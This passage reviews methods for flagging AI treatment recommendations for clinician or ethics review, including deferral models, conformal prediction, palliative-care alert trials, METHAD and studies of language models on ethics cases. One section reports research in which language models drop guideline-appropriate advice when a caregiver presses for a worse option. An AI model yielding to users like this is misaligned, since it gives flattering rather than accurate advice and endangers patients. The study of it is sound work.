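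The researchers tested CoDoC, which decides which scans need human readers, on mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 414 of these women within 39 months. English centres have two readers examine every mammogram and may call in a third to arbitrate. Compared with this process, the simulated programme using CoDoC found as many cancers, called back 41 women per 1,000 instead of 48, and needed 0.7 human readings per scan instead of 2.1.

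The results for tuberculosis were mixed. Dvijotham and colleagues paired CoDoC with five commercial image readers, using chest X-rays of 23,954 people at three centres in Dhaka. For three of the readers, CoDoC reduced false alarms without missing significantly more cases, raising specificity by between 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points. It brought no gain for the two strongest products. Even when the researchers trained the rejector on the test cases, which should inflate any method's results, they found almost no room for improvement. So a hospital cannot assume that passing the cases where the AI is least confident to a doctor will help, because it helps only where the doctor is better on some cases and the score identifies them.

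CoDoC also coped with unfamiliar patients after it was tuned on local scans. The English and American mammogram software performed clearly worse on women from a US community screening centre that was not included in its training. After the researchers tuned the rejector on 8,783 scans from that centre, the combination beat both the software and the local radiologists while cutting human readings by 55%. The tuning required local scans with known outcomes, which a hospital that has just bought a tool may not have.

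*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI help. The radiologists alone were 91.9% accurate and the software 92.0%. Ordinary learning to defer also reached 92.0%. A version that could also send a case to the radiologists together with the software's opinion reached 97.5% and deferred 38.2% of cases. But this version did just as well when its only input was the condition the reader was looking for. It had apparently learned whether to rely on the software, the radiologists or both for each condition, and gained nothing from the individual image.

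A rejector has to be trained on cases with known correct answers. Dvijotham and colleagues got theirs from biopsies and a genetic test for tuberculosis, but no test can show afterwards whether intensive care was right for the newborn with severe bleeding in her brain. If a developer used past doctors' choices as the correct answers, the rejector would learn to flag cases in which the software is likely to differ from the usual choice, and it would not flag a contested recommendation that matched that choice.

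A deferral with reasons could be more useful in such cases. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a system in which a language model passes uncertain cases to a human along with the main reasons for and against a diagnosis. The system is meant to help the clinician settle the diagnosis, but a similar list of reasons for and against a treatment might alert the clinician to a conflict of values.

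### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers and controls how often the set contains the correct one. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, state the aim as

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

where C(x) is the set for patient x and α is the error rate that the user accepts. With α at 0.1, at least 90% of the sets should include the correct answer. A hospital could build them in four steps:

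1. Collect past cases with known correct answers that the model did not see in training.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so that a high score marks a case the model found surprising.
3. Put the scores in order and find the cut-off q. With n cases, it is the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. For 19 cases and 90% coverage, that is position 18.
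4. For a new patient, include every answer whose own score is no higher than q.

Suppose the eighteenth score is 0.75, so the set contains every treatment with a probability of at least 0.25. If the model gives surgery 0.80, radiotherapy 0.15 and watchful waiting 0.05, the set contains only surgery and the trigger does not flag the case. If the probabilities are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, the set contains surgery and radiotherapy, and the trigger flags the case because more than one treatment remains. The set can also be empty, for instance if the model gives five treatments 0.20 each. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets an empty set as a sign that the case is too unusual to classify, which would be a good reason for a separate flag.

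The method works even if the model is poorly calibrated, because a model that exaggerates its confidence produces surprising past cases and therefore a wider cut-off. However, new patients must resemble the past ones. The technical condition is exchangeability, meaning that the order in which patients arrived carries no information. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the coverage rate holds for any data under that condition. If a hospital calibrates on adults and then admits children, the 90% rate no longer applies. Even when it applies, it is an average over all patients, so coverage for a small group can be much lower.

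Machcha and colleagues tested the approach on medical examination questions, using 30% for calibration and the rest for testing. Accuracy tended to be lower when the sets were larger, so set size is a reasonable sign of probable error. The researchers then had a language model remove a key detail from each question and added the option of not answering. Human annotators judged that declining was the right response to 77.55% of the altered questions they labelled. The researchers compared one model with the annotators, and it declined only 5 of the 38 questions it should have. Removing information raised the models' uncertainty less than one might expect, and less than adding an option to decline did.

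### Asking a language model several times

Many language models come without usable probabilities, but anyone can ask them the same question repeatedly. If m of M answers agree on the most common recommendation, the share that disagrees is

1 − m/M

Suppose a model recommends chemotherapy in six of ten runs, hospice care in three and radiotherapy in one. The disagreement is 0.4, so a trigger set at 0.2 flags the case. Before disagreement can be calculated, software must group answers that mean the same thing in different words. If a model departs from its usual recommendation in one run out of ten on average, ten runs will all agree 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), and the trigger will miss the instability. With 20 runs, this happens 12% of the time.

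*Mind the Gap* (2025) combined repeated sampling with conformal prediction to produce sets of answers to clinical questions, aiming for 90% of the sets to contain the correct answer. On treatment questions, the sets from three language models contained it 86.77%, 92.25% and 91.09% of the time, with average set sizes of 1.09, 1.17 and 1.34. Unless some sets were empty, at most 9% of the first model's sets offered more than one treatment. Flagging so few cases would suit a busy hospital, but the treatment questions had a single correct answer by design. Repeated answers are much less informative on questions without one, because most of the models that Chandak and colleagues tested hardly varied their recommendations even on dilemmas that divided physicians.

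### Clinicians and withheld predictions

The simulations of CoDoC assumed that a doctor who receives a deferred case decides as if the software did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) with 259 clinicians from nine US states who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients and decided for each whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic lung disease. They had no AI help with the first three cases. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the software's predictions. For the other 134, a message that the model deferred to them replaced predictions likely to mislead.

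On the conditions that the software got wrong, clinicians without AI made the right treatment decision 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the wrong predictions and 55% for those who saw the deferral message. Deferral brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level (41% against 40%), but the rate of missed treatment rose from 31% to 42%, about the same as with the wrong predictions. Although the clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a deferral expressed no opinion, some may still have taken the missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, or concentrated on the conditions the software did mention.

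The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and withheld every wrong prediction along with few correct ones (about 11% of those withheld). A real trigger would do worse, yet even this nearly ideal one left patients undertreated. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) concludes from the experiment that deferral shifts errors rather than removing them. That is slightly too harsh, since accuracy recovered five of the twelve points it had lost, and the shortfall against clinicians working alone was not statistically significant. Experience with decision support may also help. Missed treatments rose by two points among clinicians who had used it before and by 13 among the others, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. The finding is a reason not to hide a recommendation that an ethics trigger flags, because ward staff may treat a withheld output as advice to do nothing.

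### Advice that shifts under pressure

A recommendation might also be doubtful because it changes when someone argues with it. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. The study used 450 cases about older people, children and animals, based on clinical guidelines and reference works. In each case, a simulated relative or pet owner asked a model for advice over up to five exchanges. The clinical facts stayed the same, but in some conversations the caregiver pressed for an option that was worse according to the guidelines.

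Models were much more likely to abandon appropriate advice when the caregiver pressed for a worse option. When GPT-5.6 Sol gave appropriate advice at first, it had switched to inappropriate advice by the fifth exchange in 3.9% of neutral conversations and 33.9% of those in which the caregiver wanted the worse option. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 19.3% and 70.2%. Across the models, the increase ranged from 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points. When the caregiver pressed for the correct treatment, the rates stayed close to those of the neutral conversations. The largest jump usually came right after the first follow-up message, so checking only the model's first answer would miss most of the problem.

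Another language model judged whether the advice was appropriate, and it probably exaggerated the effect. Two medical trainees who reviewed 60 conversations also found more failures under pressure, but on the matched conversations they estimated increases of 20.0 and 16.7 points, compared with 46.7 for the automated judge.

The experiment by Mishra and colleagues suggests how a hospital could test instability as a warning sign, though they did not test this themselves. Software could store the first recommendation and flag any later one that differs when no new clinical fact has entered the conversation. This rule would catch nearly all of the failures they counted, since the facts never changed. Nobody knows how many false alarms it would raise, because the researchers counted only changes from appropriate to inappropriate advice and stopped each conversation at the first failure.

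The flags would also need careful interpretation. In these cases the guidelines supported one answer, so a change under pressure was an error that a nurse or doctor could correct. If the violinist explains what her hearing means to her and the software then stops recommending the drug, that is an improvement. A change is more troubling when a relative speaks for a patient who cannot, as in many ethics consultations, because the relative's wishes may differ from the patient's. The models hardly distinguished between the two speakers. In a matched set of cases about older people, an inferior preference raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 35.4 points when the patient expressed it and 33.4 when an adult child did. Even when the advice stayed appropriate under an adult child's pressure, only 17.5% of the models' final responses asked about the patient's own wishes or recommended checking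 them. An instability flag would therefore be most useful to an ethics service if it recorded who had been speaking.

### The pancreatic cancer case

In a hypothetical case from Bisson and colleagues, a patient wants aggressive treatment but the software recommends palliative care. Suppose its confidence is 0.95 and it is well calibrated, so that 95 of every 100 such recommendations match what a panel of cancer specialists would advise. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would not flag the recommendation. Learning to defer would compare the software with the oncologist on something researchers can check, such as predicted survival, and would not defer the decision to the oncologist if the software predicts survival equally well. Ten repeated runs would probably all recommend palliative care. A check for shifting advice would not flag the case either, because the recommendation did not change when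 the patient asked for more treatment.

Conformal prediction has the best chance of catching the conflict, but only if a hospital builds it for that purpose. Each calibration case would need votes from many doctors instead of one correct answer, and the model's probabilities would have to reflect how those doctors divide. If they split 72 to 28 over third-line chemotherapy, both options would clear the 0.25 cut-off in the example above, and the trigger would flag the case. It would not flag a split of 88 to 12, though the patient might well agree with the 12. The answers of current language models do not track such divisions, so the probabilities would have to come from another source.

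Low confidence would be informative in this case if it reflected uncertainty about the facts. The record might contain an outdated assessment of the patient's general condition, or lack a genetic test of the tumour that could make another treatment possible. If the software's confidence fell to 0.6 as a result, a flag would prompt the oncologist to re-examine the patient or order the test. That flag should go to a second oncologist before an ethicist. Chow's rule assumes that the reviewer can find the right answer, but an ethics service often describes several acceptable answers to a question like this. Once the new results had confirmed the poor prognosis, the confidence would return to 0.95 and the flag would disappear, although the patient and the oncologist might still disagree.

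## Flags based on the stakes of a decision

A hospital can also decide in advance that a person must review certain recommendations regardless of the software's confidence, such as every recommendation to switch off a ventilator. The override conditions of Bisson and colleagues work this way, bringing in a person for high-risk or irreversible steps. Such a trigger can catch confident recommendations that a confidence threshold lets through. But it selects decisions in which a mistake would be serious, so it helps an ethics service only if contested outputs are common among them.

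### Rules that already call an ethicist

The closest working example of a flag based on stakes does not involve AI. Since 2013, Kaohsiung Medical University Hospital in Taiwan has required an ethics consultation whenever a patient, relative or staff member asks to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,150 adults in intensive care who had these consultations between 2013 and 2020, about 144 a year at the 1,300-bed hospital. A physician leads a team that also includes a palliative care nurse, a social worker and a psychologist. The team visits the patient, talks with the clinicians and holds a structured meeting with the family.

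Most of these patients could not have asked for a consultation themselves. Only 50 had an advance directive, a document stating what care a person would want, and 254 had expressed wishes about the end of life. For the others, relatives usually had to work out what the patient would have chosen.

The rule takes effect late because it applies only once someone proposes stopping treatment. Between 2018 and 2020, the consultation took place on average 12 days after admission to intensive care for patients with neurological disease and 14 days after admission for other patients. The team's leader sometimes also acts as the second specialist who assesses whether the patient is terminally ill, and so reviews a decision that rests partly on their own assessment. A hospital copying the rule should avoid this overlap.

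*Do we understand the intervention?* describes another service, which starts earlier. An ethics consultant reviews a case once the patient has spent five days in intensive care, because longer stays tend to bring ethical problems. The consultant checks for known sources of conflict, such as religious constraints or a lack of capacity to decide. This catches disputes before they become harder to resolve, but the consultant also has to review many patients who have none.

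### A sample list

Software could apply similar rules to its outputs by checking the recommended action and a few fields in the patient's record. The table lists possible rules for a general hospital. Matching one rule is enough to flag an output, so adding rules can increase the number of flags but not reduce it.

| Rule | Outputs it flags | Who responds first |
|---|---|---|
| Life support | Withholding or withdrawing ventilation, dialysis, tube feeding or resuscitation | Ethics service |
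| Unknown wishes | Giving or omitting a major treatment when the patient cannot decide, has no known wish and has nobody to speak for them | Ethics service |
| Compulsion | Detention, restraint or treatment against the patient's will | Ethics service, alongside any legal process |
| Scarcity | Ranking patients for a bed, organ or machine that not all of them can have | Ethics service |
| Irreversible step | A non-urgent procedure that permanently removes a bodily function, such as sterilisation | Second clinician, then ethics service if values remain in dispute |
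| Predicted death | A risk of dying within six months of 30% or more | Treating doctor, for a conversation about the patient's goals |

The rule on unknown wishes covers giving treatment as well as omitting it. By default, hospitals often keep treating patients whose wishes are unknown, so a rule limited to withdrawing treatment would miss months of unwanted treatment. A nurse interviewed for *The Influence of Hospital Policies on Clinicians’ Decisions* said staff usually assume a patient without a representative wants everything done until they find someone connected with the patient. Patients without a representative account for more than 5% of deaths in intensive care, according to *Jewish Values in Medical Decision-making for Unrepresented Patients*.

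The word "irreversible" also needs narrowing, because removing an inflamed appendix is irreversible, and so is letting a cancer spread while the patient waits. The scarcity rule has a different problem. Software that ranks patients applies the same criteria to all of them, so reviewing one patient's place in the queue comes too late to examine those criteria. The AI oversight committee and the ethics service would have to examine them before the hospital starts using the tool.

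### Three patients

In the pancreatic cancer case, the software recommends palliative care to a patient who wants more chemotherapy. Only the predicted-death rule would flag this case, assuming that the estimated risk exceeds 30%. The other rules would not apply because a third-line drug that extends survival very little hardly counts as life support, the patient can speak, nobody is using force, and the drug is not scarce. The flag would prompt the oncologist to talk with the patient about goals, which helps if the oncologist has not yet asked what the patient hopes to gain from further treatment. If the hospital's rule calls a palliative care specialist instead, the patient is sent to the service that the software recommended, and nobody independent examines the recommendation.

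The hospital could widen the life-support rule to cover any recommendation against a treatment that might prolong life. The rule would then flag this case, but also a great many uncontroversial decisions about dying patients. A list that names only dangerous actions would miss this case. It would flag a recommendation for the chemotherapy, because the treatment is toxic, but not a recommendation against it.

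The list does worse when a routine decision is contested. Suppose a decision aid recommends heparin injections to prevent blood clots in a woman recovering from a hip operation. Heparin comes from pig intestines, and she avoids pork products for religious reasons. Hospitals give the drug every day and its effect wears off within hours, so no rule applies. If she is alert, her doctor can tell her where the drug comes from and discuss a synthetic alternative. But suppose she is delirious and her failing kidneys make the alternative unsuitable. Her son says her faith permits the drug when her health is at stake, while her daughter says her mother would refuse it anyway. Even the rule on unknown wishes does not flag the recommendation, since she has two people to speak for her.

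A rule that flags every patient with a recorded religion would cover a large part of the ward without identifying who would refuse a medicine, because members of the same faith disagree about what it requires. Asking all patients on admission whether they would refuse any medicines would be more useful and take less work.

In the third case, an elderly man has had a massive brain haemorrhage. Two neurologists agree that he will not regain consciousness. Years earlier he wrote that he would not want to be kept on a ventilator in this condition, and his wife and children confirm it. The software recommends withdrawing the ventilator, and everyone involved agrees. The life-support rule flags the output anyway, and a review is unlikely to change the decision.

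The hospital could exempt cases in which the patient's written wish matches the AI's output and the family and two specialists agree. That would avoid few reviews in a hospital like Kaohsiung's, where only about 4% of the patients had a directive. Exempting every case in which nobody objects would avoid far more, but it would depend on the treating team hearing about objections from people who might not speak up, such as a junior nurse or a daughter.

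### Predicted death as a trigger

Hospitals have tested software for the last rule in the table on a large scale. These systems call palliative care specialists or prompt doctors to talk with patients, so they provide only indirect evidence about ethics review. One example is Palliative Connect, developed at the University of Pennsylvania. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, it uses 30 factors from the electronic record to score a patient's likely prognosis over six months. In the pilot study, *Electronic health record mortality prediction model for targeted palliative care* (2019), a predicted risk of death of 0.3 or more triggered a palliative care consultation on the second day in hospital, unless the patient's own team declined it.

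The researchers compared 134 admissions during eight weeks with the trigger against 138 similar admissions from an earlier period. The number of consultations rose from 22 to 85, or from 16% of admissions to 63%. The researchers report a 74% increase, but they divided the 63 additional consultations by the new total, and the rate rose almost fourfold. Documentation of patients' wishes for future care rose from 17% of admissions to 28%. Hospice referrals and changes in resuscitation status did not differ significantly. The study was not randomised and covered a single hospital, so other changes between the two periods could explain part of the result.

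Doctors declined about 43% of the triggered consultations, often because they thought they were already meeting the patient's needs or that the patient had none at the time. No patients or caregivers refused a consultation that the doctors had accepted.

The cut-off of 0.3 also reflects a value judgment. Under the threshold formula for treatment, H/(H + B), acting at 30% makes sense if missing a consultation with a patient who will die is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as holding an unnecessary one. The average predicted risk in the pilot was 0.5, so if the model was accurate, about half of the patients would still be alive after six months. A trial planned for 48 hospitals and more than 78,000 patients, listed on Syfrah, uses a cut-off of 70% risk of death within one year. If the risk were constant through the year, this would equal a six-month risk of about 45% and a ratio of 1.2.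 A hospital short of palliative care staff might choose the stricter cut-off for that reason alone. The formula also wrongly assumes that only people who are about to die benefit from palliative care.

Later trials used simpler rules on many more patients. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) tested having the record system automatically order a consultation for people aged 65 or older with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Eleven US hospitals switched to the automatic order one after another, in random sequence, and the main analysis covered 24,065 patients. Of those with the automatic order, 43.9% had a consultation, compared with 16.6% under usual care. Patients with the automatic order did not have shorter stays, but they had higher odds of leaving hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order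 (odds ratio 1.40) or going to a hospice (1.30).

In cancer clinics, the effects extended to treatment. CancerNetwork's *Intervention Increases Palliative Cancer Care Consultations, Lowers EOL Care* describes a trial at 15 community clinics in which an algorithm scored patients with advanced lung cancer or some digestive cancers. That group would include the patient with pancreatic cancer. Physicians had 48 hours to opt out of a palliative care referral. They let 89.5% of the referrals stand, and 62.6% of those patients agreed to the referral. According to Winship Cancer Institute's *Algorithm-based approach improves access to palliative care*, 43.9% of patients in the trigger group had a palliative care visit, against 8.3% of the others. The rate of chemotherapy in the last 14 days of life fell from 16.1% to 6.5%.

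*Automated EHR Alerts Strengthen Palliative Care Access* summarises a meta-analysis by Hou, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *npj Digital Medicine*, which pooled seven randomised trials with 125,666 patients. Some trials used predictions of death, while others relied on age and diagnosis, the length of an intensive care stay, or a questionnaire about unmet needs. The table shows the pooled results as risk ratios, where 1 means no difference from usual care.

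| Outcome | Trials | Patients | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palliative care consultation | 5 | 26,701 | 2.67 |
| Do-not-resuscitate documentation | 2 | 15,898 | 1.22 |
| Hospice use | 2 | 99,101 | 0.97 |
| Death in hospital | 2 | not stated | 1.13 |

The hospice result shows little about what a consultation does, because at least 72,400 of its 99,101 patients were in trials that did not contribute to the consultation result. The pooled figures therefore do not contradict the increase that Courtright, Madden and colleagues found.

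The result for deaths in hospital is harder to interpret. It was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the summary attributes it to earlier recognition of dying and more comfort-focused care. That explanation is plausible, but deaths in hospital alone cannot show whether patients died sooner or died there instead of at home. In the trial of automatic orders, the raw death rates of 4.7% and 4.2% give a similar ratio of 1.12, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.86, with a confidence interval that included 1. Adjustment matters because the hospitals adopted the automatic order over time, so the raw comparison also reflects other changes between earlier and later months.

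### From palliative care to ethics review

*The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI tools in end-of-life care, stresses that palliative care applies at any stage of illness and alongside treatment of the disease. A palliative care specialist treats pain, supports the family and recommends a plan, whereas an ethics consultant only advises on which plans are acceptable. Both help patients explain what they want. But in the pancreatic cancer case, palliative care is one of the options in dispute, so even a fair palliative care specialist is a poor choice as the neutral party.

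The trials show that an automatic flag can change what busy staff do, and that much of the effect depends on who must act to stop it. They also show that a high risk is an imperfect sign of need. Golestani and Bollig (2026), in *Trigger-Based Referral and Needs Assessment in the Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed the evidence and found that the only direct comparison came mainly from one multicentre study, in which the usual triggers did little to distinguish families with serious unmet needs. They conclude that a trigger should lead to further assessment but should not make a referral mandatory. *Building a presence* reports experience in several health systems that supports this conclusion, since the algorithms picked out many patients whom staff found unsuitable after reading their charts.

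Mayo Clinic's system flags more direct signs of need, such as pain, stress on caregivers and conversations about goals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI ‘heat map’ driving Mayo’s palliative care expansion*. A member of the palliative care team monitors the flags and adjusts for staffing. In a randomised trial, timely referrals rose by 44% and readmissions within 60 days fell by 25%. Jacob Strand, Mayo's chair of palliative care, said clinicians were sceptical of the system's recommendations where their team had not first built a relationship with the palliative care team. An ethics service that bedside staff rarely see could expect at least as much scepticism.

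### Whether the prompt already steers care

A critic may object that a trigger based on predicted death, though meant to protect patients from a hidden value judgment, introduces another, because the prediction can itself change a patient's care. Doctors may discuss limiting treatment with a patient flagged as likely to die but not with other patients. If they then withdraw treatment and the patient dies, the record will show the prediction as correct, and a model trained on such records will learn to repeat it.

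There is good evidence that prompts change decisions. *Conflict in intensive care units* cites a trial of 199 patients in which early triggered palliative consultation raised the share who moved to a do-not-resuscitate or do-not-intubate order from 23.4% to 50.5%, with no difference in mortality. This fits the critic's account, but it would also happen if many patients had never wanted resuscitation and nobody had asked them. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing whether care matched the patients' goals. The meta-analysis found no significant difference in this, but only two trials with 262 participants had measured it.

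Katherine Courtright, who led the Palliative Connect study, replies for the designers in Relias Media's *Many More Palliative Care Consults With Predictive Analytics* that the system assesses all patients in the same way, shows clinicians which are at highest risk, and leaves the decision to the clinician. She also warns that hospitals should check such models for unintended effects on disparities in care before using them widely. If a model overestimated risk for one group, patients in that group would face more conversations about limiting treatment than equally ill patients in other groups.

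How free clinicians are to refuse depends on the design. In the trial of automatic orders, clinicians cancelled fewer than 10% of the orders, according to Penn Medicine's *Scalable strategy increases inpatient palliative care*. Courtright took this as a sign that clinicians generally found the approach acceptable, but it could also reflect the effort of cancelling, since people tend to leave defaults alone. Doctors in the Palliative Connect pilot clearly did feel free to refuse, as they declined 43% of consultations.

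The wording of a prompt also seems to matter. *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (Courtright, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared two prompts in 17 intensive care units. One asked clinicians to record how well they expected the patient to function in six months. The other asked whether they had offered a comfort-focused alternative and, if not, why not. Only the groups that received the comfort-care question, alone or with the other prompt, had more discharges to hospice. With the comfort-care question alone, 10.9% of patients were discharged to hospice, against 7.3% under usual care, and comfort-care orders came after 3.6 days instead of 4.5. Neither prompt changed mortality or length of stay. The study examined 22 secondary outcomes, so one of these differences could be due to chance, but both fit the question's focus on comfort care.

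An ethics trigger should therefore ask about the patient's goals without suggesting an answer. It could also require a decision without making any option the default. A follow-up trial in six University of Pennsylvania hospitals uses this design. Its alert asks clinicians to choose whether to provide palliative care themselves, call a specialist or defer the care for now, according to BiotechHunter's *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge*.

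Asking doctors whether they agree with the prediction is a weaker safeguard. In the small pilot study *Using Electronic Health Record Mortality Data to Promote Goals-of-Care Discussions*, hospital doctors agreed with the predicted 30-day risk for every patient in the intervention group. The predictions may have been good, but doctors who simply accepted the number would have given the same answers. Having doctors record their own estimates before seeing the software's would distinguish independent agreement from simple acceptance. For the patient with pancreatic cancer, the oncologist could also write down what the patient hopes to gain from a third treatment before seeing the word "palliative" on the screen.

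## Software that looks for ethical conflict

A list of high-stakes actions doesn't account for disagreement, so it flags the ventilator withdrawal that everyone supports and misses the woman whose children disagree about heparin, a routine drug. A program that analyzed the whole case might tell these two patients apart. Researchers have been building programs that give ethical advice since at least 2006, and one of them, METHAD, produces a score that a hospital could use to flag cases. Newer language models can read ordinary clinical notes, so they could look for conflicts that nobody has entered into a form.

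### METHAD

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) presented METHAD, a "medical ethics advisor" from the Technical University of Munich, as a proof of concept. An earlier program, from 2006, had handled little more than competent patients who refuse a beneficial treatment. METHAD also covers abortion, consent in minors, advance directives and futile treatment, but it only answers whether doctors should go ahead with a particular treatment.

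The user fills in 20 fields, including how much the treatment could lengthen life or improve its quality, how likely that is, what harm the treatment could do, and how much risk the patient accepts. Other fields cover whether the patient can decide, how well an advance directive fits the situation, and how well a representative knows the patient's wishes.

The answers feed a fuzzy cognitive map, which in METHAD is a network of 21 nodes joined by 54 weighted connections. Some nodes hold facts about the case and others stand for autonomy, beneficence and nonmaleficence. Each node multiplies the values of the nodes that feed it by the weights of the connections, adds them up, and squeezes the sum s into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function. A common choice is

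value = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Suppose "can decide" and "is an adult" both have a value of 1 and feed the autonomy node with weights of 1.5 and 0.5. Their weighted sum, s, is then 2, which gives autonomy a value of 0.88. If "can decide" drops to one third, s is 1 and autonomy falls to 0.73. The program repeats this calculation across the network until the values settle. The output node then holds a score from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly for it), and METHAD counts 0.5 or more as a recommendation to treat.

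Ethicists chose the nodes, and a genetic algorithm set the weights. The algorithm starts with random sets of weights, keeps the sets whose scores come closest to the known answers, and combines and alters them over many rounds. The answers came from 69 cases, most of them in published casebooks. When a book gave no answer, the team's ethicists supplied the one a committee would most likely have reached.

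The researchers trained the map on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three different splits. It agreed with the ethicists in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. Test agreement ranged from 92% for patients who refuse treatment to 27% for mental health, which had only three cases in all. It was 60% for futile treatment, the group that would include the patient with pancreatic cancer.

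METHAD leaves out justice because countries and philosophers disagree about how to distribute care fairly, and Meier and colleagues did not want to build one theory into a pilot. METHAD therefore cannot help decide between two patients who need the same bed.

At first METHAD also leaned towards treating competent patients against their will, with scores 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answers. In many training cases, treatment had gone together with a large gain in life expectancy and few side effects, and the map had not learned that a refusal can override these. The team corrected this by adding case variants in which autonomy was decisive.

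### A middle band of scores

Meier and colleagues note that a graded score can be used to identify borderline cases that need more scrutiny, but they did not build a review trigger based on it. A hospital could do so by sending every case with a score between 0.4 and 0.6 to a human.

But a score near 0.5 does not always mean a hard case. In a simplified map, for example, only two nodes might feed the output, the treatment's benefit (weight 4) and the patient's objection (weight −4).

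- An operation would almost certainly save a patient who firmly objects to it, so both nodes stand at 0.9. Then s = 3.6 − 3.6 = 0, and the score is 0.5.
- A skin cream would help slightly and the patient is slightly reluctant, so both nodes stand at 0.1. Then s = 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and the score is again 0.5.
- The operation comes up again, but further training has doubled the weight of an objection to −8. Now s = 3.6 − 7.2 = −3.6, and the score is 0.03.

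The middle band would flag the skin cream as readily as the operation. It would also stop flagging the operation once the map was trained to follow refusals, even though the benefit and the objection would be as strong as before.

A better rule would compare the nodes and flag a case only when benefit and objection both exceed, say, 0.7. This rule would flag the operation but not the skin cream, whichever weight is used. But it detects conflicts between principles, which are not always contested. Most ethicists agree that a competent adult may refuse even life-saving treatment, so flagging every firm refusal would send many cases to review when informed people already agree on what to do.

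The scores are also too imprecise for a narrow band. On the test cases, they differed from the ethicists' ratings by 0.23 on average. METHAD's scoring counts an output of 0.55 as agreement with ethicists who rated the treatment at 1.0, so the band could flag a case they had no doubt about.

METHAD cannot start by itself. A doctor who takes the time to enter 20 values probably already suspects an ethical problem, so the program would miss cases where nobody suspects one. A hospital could fill in some fields from the electronic record, but the record seldom includes a patient's attitude to risk.

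### Language models on clinical ethics cases

Language models do not need someone to fill in a form. Most studies of them in clinical ethics test whether they answer ethical questions correctly, which is only indirect evidence of whether they can recognize that a case raises one.

Mugu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, put 44 hypothetical cases about patient autonomy to ChatGPT 4o, LLaMA 3.1 and Gemini 1.5. Each case ended in a yes-or-no question, and the researchers compared the answers with the majority view of five physicians. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

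κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which the two sides agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance. Gemini agreed with the physicians on 22 of the 44 cases, no better than chance, so its kappa was 0. LLaMA agreed on 26 (0.14) and ChatGPT on 27 (0.32).

The researchers then revised the prompts until they could resolve no more disagreements. Agreement rose to 38–40 of the 44 cases, with kappas of 0.73 to 0.82, similar to the kappa among the physicians (0.77). They report no test on new cases, so part of the gain may come from fitting the prompts to these 44.

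One of their examples is more informative about flags than the totals. A teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery, though not urgently. When the researchers asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini answered yes, because the operation was in her best interest. The researchers then had ChatGPT rewrite the question to ask whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority". This time Gemini answered no, because the girl's parents had to agree. Gemini applied the rule on consent once the question mentioned it, but had not raised the issue unprompted, as a trigger must.

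Models can also find an ethical conflict that is not there. *Like Humans, AI Can Jump to Conclusions* (2025), an announcement from the New York hospital system Mount Sinai, describes an experiment in which Soffer, Sorin and colleagues altered well-known dilemmas. In one, religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. The altered version stated that the parents had already consented, yet many models still recommended overriding a refusal. The announcement gives no error rates, but the result suggests that a model may react to a case's resemblance to a textbook dilemma. A review trigger built on that reaction would flag famous conflicts too often and might miss unfamiliar ones.

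Newer models do well on examinations. In *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 answered 90% of 200 ethics and legal questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 70%, compared with an average of about 71% among the question banks' human users. But every question had one correct answer, so these scores are little evidence of how the models handle cases on which informed people differ.

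In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short dilemmas, each asking whether to take a proposed action, and set no correct answers. They gave each dilemma three times to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B. The models typically rated their confidence between 0.75 and 0.95, and four of the five gave the same answer all three times in at least 90% of cases.

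The five models disagreed with one another more often than with themselves. At least one dissented in 27 of the 59 cases that all of them answered. A hospital might therefore ask several models and flag a case when they split. In this study, that rule would have flagged nine of the 17 cases that the researchers had labelled easy and four of the eight they had labelled hard, so the splits hardly followed difficulty. However, the hard group is too small to settle whether they do, and none of the three researchers who labelled the cases was a trained ethicist. The hospital's choice of models would also affect which cases it flagged. Without Llama-3-8B, the weakest model, the number of split cases falls from 27 to 14.

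### Tests of noticing a conflict

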